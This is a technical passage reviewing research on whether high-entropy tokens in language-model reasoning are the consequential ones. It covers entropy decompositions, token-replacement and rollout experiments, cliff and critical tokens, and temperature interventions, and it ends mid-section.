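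There is little evidence on whether difficulty raises token entropy. Wang and colleagues used only AIME problems, which are all hard. Papamichalis and Ruane report entropies for a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Its average entropy was lower on the harder of two problem sets, at 0.45 nats on MATH-500 and 0.56 nats on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. When they gave the model its own finished reasoning and asked for the answer, it was right 34.2% of the time on MATH-500 and 75.5% on GSM8K. However, the two sets also differ in style and notation. An experimenter can control for difficulty by comparing positions within the same solution, or positions where the model has a similar chance of success.

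### Planning tokens

The common-cause explanation predicts that uncertainty will accompany choices of strategy. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* is useful here because it identifies such choices without using entropy. It takes every phrase of three to five words in a large collection of successful solutions and groups those with similar meanings, such as different ways of proposing a new approach. It then keeps the 20% of groups that appear in the most solutions. Tokens inside a phrase from these groups count as planning tokens, and all others as execution tokens.

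If planning were unrelated to entropy, 30% of planning tokens would fall in the top 30% by entropy. More than half did, so planning tokens were at least about 1.7 times as common among uncertain tokens as they would be by chance.

Planning tokens still made up fewer than 10% of those uncertain tokens, partly because they are rare in the text. Suppose 4% of all tokens are planning tokens, and 60% of those planning tokens are uncertain. Uncertain planning tokens are then 2.4% of all tokens, which is 8% of the uncertain tokens if those are the top 30% by entropy. Even if every planning token were uncertain, the share would be about 13%. An association can therefore be real but of limited use for selection, since a method that picks the top 30% by entropy would mostly pick other tokens.

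The definition may also understate the link. It labels every token in a phrase, including the predictable ones. Once the model has written "let's try a different", the word "approach" is nearly certain, although the model may have been very uncertain a few tokens earlier about whether to change course. The definition also misses strategic choices that don't use a stock phrase. Writing "let x be the width" can commit a solution to algebra, but it may count as execution. The 10% figure is therefore better read as the share of uncertain tokens that fall inside common planning phrases than as the share that involve a real decision.

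### Separating connectives from content

Papamichalis and Ruane split the vocabulary into a set of 71 connectives plus formatting tokens and a set of everything else, which they call content. Their formula divides token entropy exactly into uncertainty about whether to write a connective, which connective and which content token.

Let s be the total probability of all tokens in the connective set. The entropy of the choice between a connective and content is that of a coin that lands on "connective" with probability s:

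H_gate = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s)

For the choice of connective, dividing the probabilities within the connective set by s makes them add up to one, and H_conn is the entropy of the result. Dividing the content probabilities by 1 − s gives H_content in the same way. The token entropy is then exactly:

H = H_gate + s × H_conn + (1 − s) × H_content

Suppose the model gives "thus" a probability of 0.3, "so" 0.3, "12" 0.3 and "7" 0.1. The connectives have a total probability of 0.6, so H_gate is 0.97 bits. The two connectives are equally likely, so H_conn is one bit, which contributes 0.60 bits when weighted by 0.6. The content probabilities rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. Their entropy is 0.81 bits, which contributes 0.32 bits when weighted by 0.4. The three parts add up to 1.90 bits, which matches the entropy calculated directly from the four probabilities. Only about a sixth of the uncertainty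 at this position is about which number to write.

The same formula explains the ranking of the two positions that Papamichalis and Ruane constructed. At the first, a boundary between thoughts, the model is equally likely to write a connective or content, so H_gate is 0.69 nats. Several connectives are possible, but the content is nearly certain, with an H_content of 0.08 nats. At the second position, in the middle of a calculation, the model is unlikely to write a connective, and H_content is 1.34 nats.

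If four connectives are equally likely at the first position, H_conn is 1.39 nats and contributes half of that to the total, which is 0.69 + 0.69 + 0.04, or about 1.43 nats. If the probability of a connective at the second position is close to zero, the total there is about 1.34 nats. The first position therefore has higher token entropy, while the second has higher content entropy.

In general, the two rankings disagree when the position with less content entropy has enough extra entropy from the other choices to have the higher total entropy. Papamichalis and Ruane prove that this happens throughout a region of possible distributions, so it doesn't require exact values.

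They then measured how often the connective side drives high entropy in real models. Among the most uncertain fifth of positions, it drove the entropy at 26% to 41% of them for models with extra mathematical training or training on R1's outputs, and at 0% to 3% for GPT-2 and Pythia, two older model families. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models fell in between, at 19% to 24%, when they processed solutions someone else had written. The share rose to 33% to 35% when two of these models wrote their own solutions, so the difference between kinds of model depends partly on whose text they are processing.

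These shares suggest that connectives make up a substantial minority of high-entropy positions, though a smaller one than a list headed by "wait" and "thus" might suggest, and that content makes up the rest. But "content" here means any token outside the connective set, whether the choice is between "company" and "company's" or between 12 and 7, so high content entropy doesn't necessarily mean that the model is uncertain about the problem. The split also depends on which words are in the connective set, and Papamichalis and Ruane tested only models with up to three billion parameters.

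### Evidence that connectives steer the reasoning

Despite this division, uncertainty about connectives may still be harmful. In the small model trained on R1's outputs, a connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the next content token. The figure rose to about 1.01 nats when Papamichalis and Ruane also counted how many tokens passed before that content appeared.

Some of this information could be purely grammatical. "Because" and "for example" call for different sentences even if both sentences support the same conclusion.

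Park and Lei changed connectives in solutions to deductive problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Replacing one connective with another chosen at random made 22.8% of correct solutions incorrect, compared with 13.0% when they replaced other high-entropy tokens with random tokens. Substitution importance can thus differ between kinds of token even when both are typically uncertain, as one would expect if word class matters separately from entropy.

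The comparison is suggestive but confounded. The two groups of tokens were not matched on entropy, and a random connective disturbs the text differently from a random word. A model may be able to ignore an obviously misplaced word, but a plausible "however" can lead it to write something that contrasts with the previous sentence.

Replacing a connective with one of the same logical type, such as "but" with "however", made 21.7% of correct solutions wrong, almost as many as a random replacement did. This weakens the claim that such words are interchangeable. It also casts doubt on logical meaning as the explanation for the damage, because a swap that keeps the meaning should then have done less harm. The position itself may be sensitive, so that almost any change there alters the reasoning that follows.

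Meaning seems to matter more when a replacement corrects a wrong solution. Park and Lei's most successful type of change, replacing a causal connective such as "therefore" with one that introduces an example, corrected 38.6% of the wrong solutions where they tried it. They selected the best results from many combinations, so the true rate may be lower.

Park and Lei also tried to improve reasoning by controlling connectives. In one method, they trained models on pairs of connectives, one that had led to the right answer and one that had led to a wrong answer, and adjusted only their relative probability. Accuracy on ZebraLogic rose from 38.8% to 40.4% for the smaller Gemma model and from 53.2% to 55.6% for a larger one. On some other tests, accuracy fell slightly. The ZebraLogic test set has 500 puzzles, so gains of this size could easily be partly due to chance.

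The training also lowered the smaller model's entropy at connectives, so in this case higher accuracy came with less uncertainty. But the training also changed which connective the model preferred, and that change alone could have improved accuracy.

### Definitions that include uncertainty

Some definitions guarantee that important tokens will be uncertain. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained small GPT-2 models to add numbers step by step in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*. Each model first learned to add numbers up to a certain length and then had to add longer ones. It often failed when processing the extra digit, because it treated the number as if it were shorter. Whenever it made this mistake, the final answer was wrong.

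Vassoyan and colleagues call a token critical if a mistake there usually makes the final answer wrong and the model is substantially more uncertain there than elsewhere. This definition excludes tokens where the model is confident. Suppose an answer contains ten tokens where a mistake would usually make the final answer wrong, and the model is uncertain at five of them. Only those five count as critical, so anyone who checks whether critical tokens are uncertain will find that all of them are.

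The finding behind the definition is not circular, because the extra digit identifies the critical tokens without reference to entropy. Vassoyan and colleagues measured certainty on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means zero entropy. Certainty was 0.33 lower at the critical tokens than at the others in models that had learned sums with up to three digits, and 0.13 lower in models that had learned up to seven. The example fits the common-cause explanation well, because the unfamiliar length both makes the model uncertain and creates a point where a mistake ruins the sum.

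It doesn't follow that uncertainty identifies fatal mistakes in general. Models that had learned longer sums tended to make other kinds of errors, such as miscopying a digit or writing a token twice. The definition excludes any such error that a model makes confidently, however damaging it is. Vassoyan and colleagues point out that their training method, which relaxes a constraint where the original model was uncertain, does not address overconfidence.

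Wang and colleagues build in the association more directly by calling every high-entropy token a forking token. Forking tokens are then uncertain by definition, but showing that they change the direction of the reasoning requires a separate test. Wang and colleagues attempted one in their experiment with different temperatures.

Selecting which positions to test can have the same effect without any special definition. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* shortlists positions by entropy before it tests replacements, which saves a lot of computation. It finds important tokens only at uncertain positions because it tests no others. To find out whether importance rises with entropy, an experimenter has to replace tokens at confident positions too.

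## Replacing a token and regenerating the rest

A replacement experiment changes one token in a finished text and has the model write everything after it again. This measures substitution importance directly.

### The procedure

In their 2024 study, Bigelow and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. At each position of the base path, they tried every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten per position, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They used Google's Gemini Flash to extract the final answers.

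To average the answers, they turn each one into a list with a single 1 in it. On a question with options A to D, the answer B becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). Writing R for the list from one rollout, the outcome distribution for token w at position t is:

o(t, w) = the average of R over the rollouts that continue from w

If 18 of 30 rollouts end in A and 12 in B, this is (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). The outcome distribution for the whole position weights each candidate by its probability:

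o(t) = Σ p(w) o(t, w)

Bigelow and colleagues also weight each rollout by the probability of its text. This weighting can count likely continuations twice, because they already turn up more often in a random sample, and it can let a few rollouts dominate the result. A plain average of the rollouts avoids both problems.

The distance between two outcome distributions is the square root of the summed squared differences in each answer's probability. When only two answers are possible, a distance of 0.6 means that about 42 percentage points of probability have moved from one answer to the other.

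One of their questions required GPT-3.5 to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. Robin Tunney, the correct answer, was the most common answer across rollouts until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", an actress born on the same day in 1967. From then on, nearly all rollouts ended with Mia Sara. Forcing "Robin" at that position produced a completely different outcome distribution. The text before the name was identical in both branches, so the name caused the difference.

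### Two tests for forks

In the first test, Bigelow and colleagues look for sudden changes along the base path. They calculate how far the outcome distribution at each position has moved from the one at the start. They then fit straight lines to this series and estimate how many breaks there are. They accept that there is a break if one or more breaks are over nine times as probable as none.

Measuring distance from the start can miss a complete change of answer. Suppose the rollouts begin evenly split between two answers. Certainty about the first is as far from that split as certainty about the second, so a jump straight from one to the other would leave the distance unchanged.

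The second test covers tokens the model could have written but did not. At each position, it adds up the probabilities of all alternatives whose outcome distribution differs from the original token's by more than 0.6. This sum is called the hazard, h(t). The survival rate is the chance of generating the whole text without drawing such an alternative. The paper prints it as one minus the product of the hazards, which would stay close to 1 whenever the hazards are small. The usual formula, the product of 1 − h(t) over all positions, fits the low rates in the results much better. With it, ten positions with a hazard of 5% each give a survival rate of 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.

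The table shows the results for the seven tasks, with 30 questions planned for each.

| Task | Answers with at least one sudden change | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of names) | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 43% | 0.13 |
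| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze (writing a short story) | 7% | 0.27 |

With so few questions, these percentages are rough. Eight answers out of 30 (27%) are compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 46%.

The two tests can also give different results. On CoinFlip, the outcome distribution never changed suddenly along the base path, but the survival rate was only 0.20, meaning that many alternative tokens along that path would have led to different outcomes.

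A token can change which answer a model is likely to give without changing its chance of being correct. In one GSM8K problem, the most common answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by". Both were wrong (the correct answer was 21), so the outcome value may hardly have depended on this seemingly trivial choice.

### Which alternatives the experiment includes

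The 5% rule builds some correlation between forks and entropy into the method. If the leading token has a probability above 95%, no alternative qualifies, so the position can't count as a fork, even if replacing the token would change every answer. A fork's entropy is therefore at least that of a 95/5 split, about 0.29 bits.

The excluded positions probably make up most of the text. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured token entropy in seven open models' solutions to mathematics problems. Depending on the model, 72% to 83% of tokens were the model's top choice at a position with entropy below this level. If GPT-3.5 is similar, the experiment left roughly three-quarters of its positions untested.

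The rule can also exclude very uncertain positions. If 40 tokens each have a probability of 2.5%, the entropy is 5.3 bits, but no token reaches 5%.

The hazard adds a second form of selection because it weights alternatives by probability. If the alternatives have a combined probability of 6%, the hazard cannot exceed 0.06, however consequential they are, while at an even split between two tokens it can reach 0.5. The hazard is therefore closer to sampling importance than to substitution importance, and uncertainty limits both the hazard and sampling importance in much the same way.

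These choices suit the original purpose of finding forks that ordinary sampling would reach. To test whether uncertain positions have a larger value spread, an experimenter would instead have to try the same number of alternatives at every position and compare their outcome values without weighting them by probability.

### Rollout noise

Even two identical branches will rarely show the same measured success rate, because each rate comes from a limited number of rollouts. If the true rate is q, the standard error of an estimate from n rollouts is √(q(1 − q)/n). If both branches have the same true rate and number of rollouts, the standard error of the difference between their estimates is √2 times as large.

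The table assumes a true success rate of 50%. The last column also assumes that an experimenter compares 100 pairs of branches, with no real difference within any pair, and picks the pair in which the alternative seems to do best.

| Rollouts per branch | Standard error of one rate | Standard error of the difference | Average size of the largest of 100 chance differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
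| 100 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.09 |

With 30 rollouts, a search through 100 tokens that don't affect success would typically turn up one that appears to change the success rate by 32 percentage points. Real forks are also likely to look larger than they are, because a search selects positions with extreme estimates. An experimenter can correct for this by running fresh rollouts at the selected positions and using only those to estimate the effect. Halving the noise takes four times as many rollouts, so large studies need a lot of compute.

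*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the change in outcome distributions is noise. The researchers ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 100 multiple-choice questions and resampled at every token, with 200 rollouts per candidate. For a reasoning model of the same size, they resampled at every sentence. When they ran 1,000 rollouts per candidate on two questions, the outcome distribution became smooth at almost every position, with abrupt changes at only a few.

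If the rollouts are independent draws, the differences between repeated estimates should shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rollouts, giving a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot. The measured slopes were between −0.48 and −0.49, so the jagged curves from few rollouts are mostly noise. The 2024 study used 30 rollouts per branch, so some of the GPT-3.5 behavior it described as chaotic may also be noise.

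*Forking Fast* also describes a way to estimate the curve with fewer rollouts. An algorithm divides the text wherever the outcome distribution changes sharply, then averages the counts from neighboring positions within each segment, giving more weight to nearer ones. In a test with 30 rollouts at every fourth token, this was as accurate as using 3.3 times as many rollouts without smoothing.

The saving is smaller at the forks. At the largest ones, smoothing was slightly less accurate than the raw data. Testing only every 16th token instead of every fourth more than doubled the error near forks.

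Smoothing also estimates o(t), which averages over the candidate tokens at a position. Neighboring positions can have the same average even when their candidates are unrelated. The result of replacing "thus" with "so" gives no estimate of what would happen if the next word were replaced. Measuring the value spread still requires enough rollouts on each branch.

### Following the chance of success

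Several methods estimate the chance of success before and after each token in one solution, and attribute the change to that token. Pivotal token search, from the Phi-4 report, is an early example. To save rollouts, it divides a solution into segments and keeps subdividing only those where the chance of success differs a lot between start and end, until it reaches single tokens. The search can miss a rise and a fall within the same segment because they can cancel out.

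This before-and-after change differs from the effect of replacing the token, because the average outcome value V before the token is written already includes the possibility that the model will write it. Writing the token therefore changes the chance of success by only (1 − p)(a − b), where p is the token's probability, a its outcome value and b the average outcome value of the alternatives. This change cannot exceed 1 − p in either direction. At the position with a 98/2 split and outcome values of 0.9 and 0.3, writing the likely token raises the chance of success from 0.888 to 0.9, or 1.2 percentage points. Replacing it with the other token would lower the chance of success by 60 percentage points. A method that tracks the chance of success along the path would almost always miss this position.

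In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) estimated the success rate after each token in wrong solutions by Llama-3-8B, using 64 rollouts per token. They define the critical token as the first one after which no rollout succeeds, if the success rate also stays below 5% after every later token. They found a critical token in all 100 wrong solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and in 99 of 100 from GSM8K. In one solution the critical token was "owed", and replacing it with "paid" often led to the right answer.

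They then forbade the critical token and made the model choose another. About 30% of single attempts succeeded, and in over 90% of cases at least one of 64 attempts did. This is strong evidence that many of the solutions could still have reached a correct answer at that point, but weaker evidence that the critical token caused the failures. The zero success rate with the token kept came from the same rollouts used to select the token. If the true chance of success were 2%, all 64 rollouts would still fail more than a quarter of the time. The success rate may also have been falling for several tokens before it reached zero.

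Critical tokens differed from the tokens that human annotators marked as errors in 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions. Numbers were the most common type of critical token on GSM8K (32 of 100), and operators were the most common on MATH. Few of these tokens resemble the "wait" and "however" of the high-entropy lists, though word type is only a rough guide to entropy.

### Cliff tokens and entropy

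Ko and colleagues look for tokens that reduce the chance of success, even if not to zero. They ran 64 rollouts after every token in 1,610 solutions. A token counts as a cliff token if the estimated success rate falls by more than ten points plus a margin for noise. In practice, the required drop is between 18 and 24 points.

A cliff token is not always a mistake, and a solution can recover from one. In one solution to an AIME problem, the chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, though neither token was the arithmetic error itself. The model later wrote "But wait" and began to correct its work, and the chance of success rose to 0.80. Of the 358 solutions with at least one cliff token, 32% still reached the right answer.

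Ko and colleagues compare entropy with measured effect directly and find that cliff tokens tend to occur where entropy is higher. They call a cliff "deterministic" if the token was the model's top choice with a probability above 99% and the entropy was below about 0.08 bits. Tokens meeting these criteria made up 9% to 48% of cliffs, depending on the model, but 64% to 78% of all tokens. Tokens at more uncertain positions that were not the top choice made up 18% to 62% of cliffs, but at most 5% of all tokens.

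Many cliff tokens are nevertheless the model's top choice. The top choice accounted for 72% to 82% of cliff tokens in three Qwen3 models and 75% in Google's Gemma-3-4B, but only 38% to 47% in three Llama models. Among all tokens, the top choice accounted for at least 95% in every model. Sampling a less likely token can explain many of the cliffs in Llama, but greedy decoding would also have chosen most of the cliff tokens in Qwen3.

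The deterministic cliffs are puzzling because a token with a probability above 99% cannot change the chance of success by as much as one point. A drop of 18 points or more at such a token is almost certainly noise. If the true success rate is 50% both before and after a token, two estimates from 64 rollouts will meet the criterion by chance about three times in 1,000. The solutions contain far more than 1,000 tokens between them, so some chance drops are likely, although they are less common where the success rate is close to 0% or 100%.

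Ko and colleagues' own retests support this reading. They ran fresh rollouts from just before and just after the first cliff token in each solution. The table gives the average difference between the two success rates, calculated from their results for correct and incorrect solutions combined.

| Model | Near-certain share of all tokens | Near-certain share of cliff tokens | Average drop in the retest (points) |
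|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 48% | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 44% | 10 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 45% | 13 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64% | 30% | 15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74% | 17% | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 22% | 26 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 74% | 9% | 26 |

Each of these tokens had first appeared to lower success by at least 18 points. In the retest, the average drop was below 18 points in the four models with the largest shares of near-certain cliffs, but stayed above 20 points in the Llama models, where such cliffs were less common. Cliff tokens as a group have a real effect, but a substantial part of the list for Qwen3 and Gemma is probably noise.

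When Ko and colleagues compared success rates every four tokens instead of after each one, they detected only 41% of the cliffs. They attribute the missed cliffs to real recoveries between the two points. Noise would produce the same pattern, because a chance drop in the estimated success rate would also disappear at the next estimate.

If most near-certain cliffs are noise, the association between real cliffs and entropy is even stronger than the published shares suggest. But that association does not show that uncertain positions have a larger value spread. A top-choice token can lower success by 18 points only if its probability is at most 82%, and the entropy is then at least 0.68 bits. Cliff tokens would therefore cluster at uncertain positions even if every position had equally consequential alternatives, as the limit explanation predicts.

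Ko and colleagues ran one replacement test in the stricter sense. They took the 17 cliff tokens in Qwen3-8B that had not been the model's top choice and replaced each with the top choice. The estimated chance of success rose in 15 cases. This confirms that some unlucky draws lower the chance of success, but the test covered only uncertain positions.

### Testing a shortlist or every position

*Reasoning Pattern Matters* shortlists the five positions with the highest entropy in each response. At each position, it replaces the token with each of the three most probable alternatives and generates ten rollouts per alternative. The position counts as a fork if more than half of the rollouts for any alternative end with a different answer from the original. The task was to decide whether two numbers in financial documents refer to the same fact.

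When the model was trained on human explanations and then with reinforcement learning, the forks included words close to the task, such as "different", "annual" and "not". With reinforcement learning alone, the words were more general, such as "but", "if" and "because". This suggests that the kind of word at a fork depends on what the model has learned. But the comparison includes only the positions that passed the test. Judging how well entropy predicts forks would also require knowing how many of the shortlisted positions failed.

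The test also runs no new rollouts from the original token, so it has no control branch. Suppose the model is equally likely to answer yes or no whatever token it writes at a position. For each alternative token, there is then a 38% chance that at least six of ten rollouts end in a different answer from the original. With three alternatives, the method would label the position a fork about 76% of the time, even though the token there has no effect on the answer. Sampling from the original token as well would show that its answers varied just as much.

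In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) test every position instead. They start with a correct solution, replace each token with the second and then the third most probable candidate, and let the model finish by greedy decoding. They call a token critical if neither replacement leads to the right answer. In one example, replacing "calculate" with "determine" preserves the answer, while replacing "consider" with "break" makes it wrong. Critical tokens usually made up less than 12% of the text.

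This method has no probability threshold, so it can identify a token as important even when the model was confident about it. For example, a model may be nearly certain of a digit it copies from the question, and still no replacement works. The definition may even favor such tokens, because a capable model should often be confident where only one token works. If the model is unsure between two good methods, either one works, so the token that chooses between them is not critical.

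Greedy decoding removes sampling noise but tests only one continuation per replacement. A replacement that leads to a correct answer in 60% of sampled continuations could still fail in its single greedy run. Where the model is confident, its second choice may be a fragment that it would almost never write. A wrong answer then shows only that nonsense can derail a solution.

Ruan and colleagues compared their selection method with selection by entropy by training five models on correct solutions, using either only the critical tokens or an equal number of high-entropy tokens. Averaged over eleven mathematics tests, training on the critical tokens made the models between 1.4 and 5.0 points more accurate than training on the high-entropy tokens. The two methods must have selected at least some different tokens, but the comparison measures importance for training and doesn't measure how much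 the selections overlap. The results are also compatible with a moderate correlation between entropy and the effects of substituting a token.

### Replacing whole sentences

Changing a single token may understate the importance of an idea, because the model can express the same idea in other words. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) address this in *Thought Anchors* by resampling whole sentences. They return to the point just before a sentence, let the model write a new one and continue to an answer. They measure the original sentence's importance by comparing the answers that follow it with the answers that follow new sentences with a different meaning.

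Sentences that set out a plan scored highly, as did a category called "uncertainty management", which covers sentences in which the model expresses doubt, reconsiders or backtracks. Because the researchers categorized sentences by their function in the text, the high score for this category is evidence about expressed uncertainty, not token entropy.

A model may also restore a step after an experimenter has removed it. If the new sentence omits a plan but the same plan appears two sentences later, the answer will probably stay the same and the plan will look unimportant. *Thought Branches* (2025), by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, deals with this by resampling until the content doesn't reappear later in the text. Some planning statements were hard to remove this way but had large effects once they were gone.

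The same problem affects token replacement. Suppose an experimenter replaces "wait" with "so", and the model accepts its faulty sum at first but writes "wait" in the next sentence. The measured effect will be small, which is accurate for that one token but a poor estimate of how much the model depends on checking its work.

### The same uncertainty in every branch

Replacing a token shows the effect of the token, not of the model's uncertainty. The entropy at that position was the same whether Bigelow and colleagues forced "Robin" or "Mia", so it cannot explain why the answers differed.

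Running the experiment at more positions would not remove this restriction, because the text also differs between positions. To test the effect of uncertainty itself, an experimenter has to change the probabilities at a single position while keeping the candidate tokens and their outcome values fixed.

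## Changing how uncertain the model is at a chosen token

The most direct way to change uncertainty at one position is to change the temperature there. This rescales logits the model has already computed, so the preceding text, the candidate tokens and the internal state stay the same. Researchers have also changed uncertainty by editing the activations that produce the logits.

### Separate temperatures for uncertain and confident positions

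Wang and colleagues set the temperature separately at uncertain and confident positions while Qwen3-8B worked on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Before each token, they classed the position as uncertain if its entropy exceeded 0.672, the cutoff for the most uncertain fifth of tokens in their sample. They varied one temperature at a time and kept the other at 1.

Lowering the temperature at uncertain positions reduced the score significantly more than lowering it at confident positions. Raising it at uncertain positions gave much better scores than raising it at confident ones, where a higher temperature could make the model write nonsense. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertain tokens benefit from a relatively high temperature, which they see as support for the idea that these tokens act as forks.

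The experimenters set the temperature themselves, so a confounder cannot explain its effect within either group. If the score falls when they lower the temperature at uncertain positions, the lower temperature caused the fall. But comparing the two groups doesn't show whether uncertainty makes a token important, because the same change in temperature is a different treatment in each.

One reason is that the confident group has four times as many positions. Suppose a higher temperature gave every position a 0.1% chance of producing a token that ruins the solution. In a solution of 5,000 tokens, the model would avoid such a token at all 1,000 uncertain positions 37% of the time, but at all 4,000 confident positions only 2% of the time. The confident group would look far more fragile, even though the risk at each position was the same.

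Lowering the temperature also affects confident and uncertain positions by different amounts, because it can only change draws in which the model would otherwise have picked something other than its most likely token. If that token has a probability of 99.9% at each of the 4,000 confident positions, ordinary sampling picks another token about four times. If each of the 1,000 uncertain positions has two candidates with a 60/40 split, ordinary sampling picks the less likely one about 400 times. (A 60/40 split has just enough entropy to pass the cutoff, if the cutoff is in nats.) Lowering the temperature at confident positions therefore changes very little of the text, however important those tokens are.

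Raising the temperature can make unsuitable tokens common even where the model was almost certain. Suppose the leading token has a probability of 99.99%, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.01% equally. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The leading token drops to about 50%, so about half of all draws are unsuitable. At a position with a 60/40 split, the same doubling only changes the split to about 55/45. The nonsense that Wang and colleagues saw could come from these unlikely tokens, in which case it is weak evidence of how much the original choices mattered.

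### The effect of temperature at one position

A short derivation shows what a temperature test measures. Let β be the inverse temperature, 1/T, so that a higher β gives a sharper distribution. If z(w) is the logit of token w, its probability is:

p(w) = exp(βz(w)) / Σ exp(βz(u))

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. As β changes, each probability changes at the rate:

dp(w)/dβ = p(w)(z(w) − z̄)

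Here z̄ is the average logit, with each token weighted by its probability. As β rises, tokens with above-average logits gain probability and the others lose it. The average outcome value at the position is V = Σ p(w)v(w). If the temperature changes only at this position, the outcome values stay fixed, so:

dV/dβ = Σ p(w)(z(w) − z̄)v(w) = Cov(z, v)

The effect of inverse temperature on the chance of success is therefore the covariance of the logits with the outcome values. It is positive if tokens with higher logits tend to lead to success, and negative if they tend to lead to failure.

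Entropy follows a different formula. Measured in nats, it changes at the rate:

dH/dβ = −β Var(z)

Raising β lowers the entropy wherever the logits differ, whether the model's preferred token is good or bad, because the entropy does not depend on the outcome values.

The table shows the effect of lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 at a position with two candidate tokens. Halving the temperature squares the ratio of their probabilities, so 7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9, or about 84% to 16%. Each arrow points from the value at temperature 1 to the value at 0.5.

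| Case | Probabilities at T = 1 | Outcome values | Chance of success | Entropy (bits) | Outcome variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model prefers the better token | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.9 / 0.3 | 0.72 → 0.81 | 0.88 → 0.62 | 0.076 → 0.047 |
| The model prefers the worse token | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.3 / 0.9 | 0.48 → 0.39 | 0.88 → 0.62 | 0.076 → 0.047 |
| The tokens are equally good | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.88 → 0.62 | 0 → 0 |
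| The model has no preference | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.9 / 0.3 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 1 → 1 | 0.09 → 0.09 |

With two candidates, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in logits times the difference in outcome values. When the better token is the more probable one, this is 0.21 × 0.85 × 0.6, or about 0.107. If the rate stayed constant, raising β from 1 to 2 would increase the chance of success by 0.107. The actual increase is 0.087 because the rate falls as the distribution sharpens.

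Entropy falls by the same amount in all three cases with a 70/30 split, but success rises in one, falls in another and stays the same in the third. The drop in entropy therefore can't explain why the results differ.

At the even split, a choice between two tokens is as uncertain as it can be, and forcing one token instead of the other would change the chance of success by 60 percentage points. But a temperature test would show no effect at this position, because equal logits stay equal at any temperature, even though the position has the highest outcome variance in the table.

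Lower entropy reduces the outcome variance by the same amount whether the model prefers the better token or the worse one. The direct-cause explanation predicts this effect for sampling importance. But Wang and colleagues measured average scores, which can rise, fall or stay the same when the variance falls, so their test does not measure whether the uncertain tokens became more or less important.

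If changing the temperature at a single position changes the average outcome, the token drawn there matters. The size of the covariance between the logits and the outcome values cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations, so the covariance is zero when every candidate has the same outcome value. But a token can also matter when temperature has no effect, because changing the temperature leaves an even split between two candidates unchanged even if they lead to different outcomes.

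When the temperature changes by a small amount at many positions, the total effect on success is the sum of the covariances at those positions, averaged over the solutions the model might write. This follows from the policy gradient theorem in reinforcement learning. The outcome values in the sum have to come from rollouts that use the same temperature settings. Positive and negative covariances can cancel, so changing the temperature at a group of very consequential tokens could have no overall effect.

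If lowering the temperature at uncertain positions lowers the score, the sum there was negative on average. The tokens that Qwen3-8B ranked higher at these positions must have led to success less often than those it ranked lower. That would be surprising if the positions were mostly choices between solution methods, because a well-trained model should tend to rank the better method higher. The cause may be repetition. A model that nearly always picks its top-ranked token can get stuck in a loop, where the tokens that continue the loop have high logits and low outcome values. The harm would then come from a lack of variety over many tokens, not from decisions at a few forks.

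### A different result from a compressed model

In *ReSET*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. They had compressed the model to four bits per number to make it faster. Their cutoff of about 0.6 again separated out the most uncertain fifth of positions. Lowering the temperature at confident positions consistently improved accuracy on AIME problems. Changing it at uncertain positions had little effect, though moderate increases helped somewhat.

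Lee and colleagues trace the improvement to digits and operators. In one solution, the compressed model gave the correct word, "three", the highest probability, but sampled "four" and reached a wrong answer. Lowering the temperature makes such errors rarer. The token with the higher logit also has the higher outcome value here, so the covariance is positive. The example also suggests that a position can have low entropy and a large value spread, although Lee and colleagues did not measure the spread with rollouts from each token.

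In both tests, moderately higher temperatures can help at uncertain positions, but the tests differ in how much lowering the temperature helps at confident positions. Compression is a likely reason for the difference, because it adds small errors to probabilities that would otherwise be very close to 0 or 1. The temperature settings also differ. The models that Lee and colleagues tested usually run at 0.6, whereas Wang and colleagues kept the group of positions they were not varying at 1.

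Lee and colleagues also found a possible confounder in the grouping. They divided responses into reasoning steps and calculated the average entropy of each. In one response, one step averaged 0.3 and another 0.9. Both usually predictable tokens, such as digits, and usually unpredictable ones had higher entropy in uncertain steps. A digit in an uncertain step could therefore pass the cutoff and receive the temperature intended for forks, even though it had only one correct value.

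A token's entropy partly reflects how difficult or open-ended the whole step is. If tokens in uncertain steps affect the answer more, token entropy will correlate with importance even if the individual token's entropy has no effect. Comparing uncertain and confident tokens within the same step would remove this confounder.

To correct the grouping, Lee and colleagues compared the entropy of each token in an uncertain step with the step's average so far. The table shows the average accuracy of five models on 120 AIME problems, with eight runs per problem.

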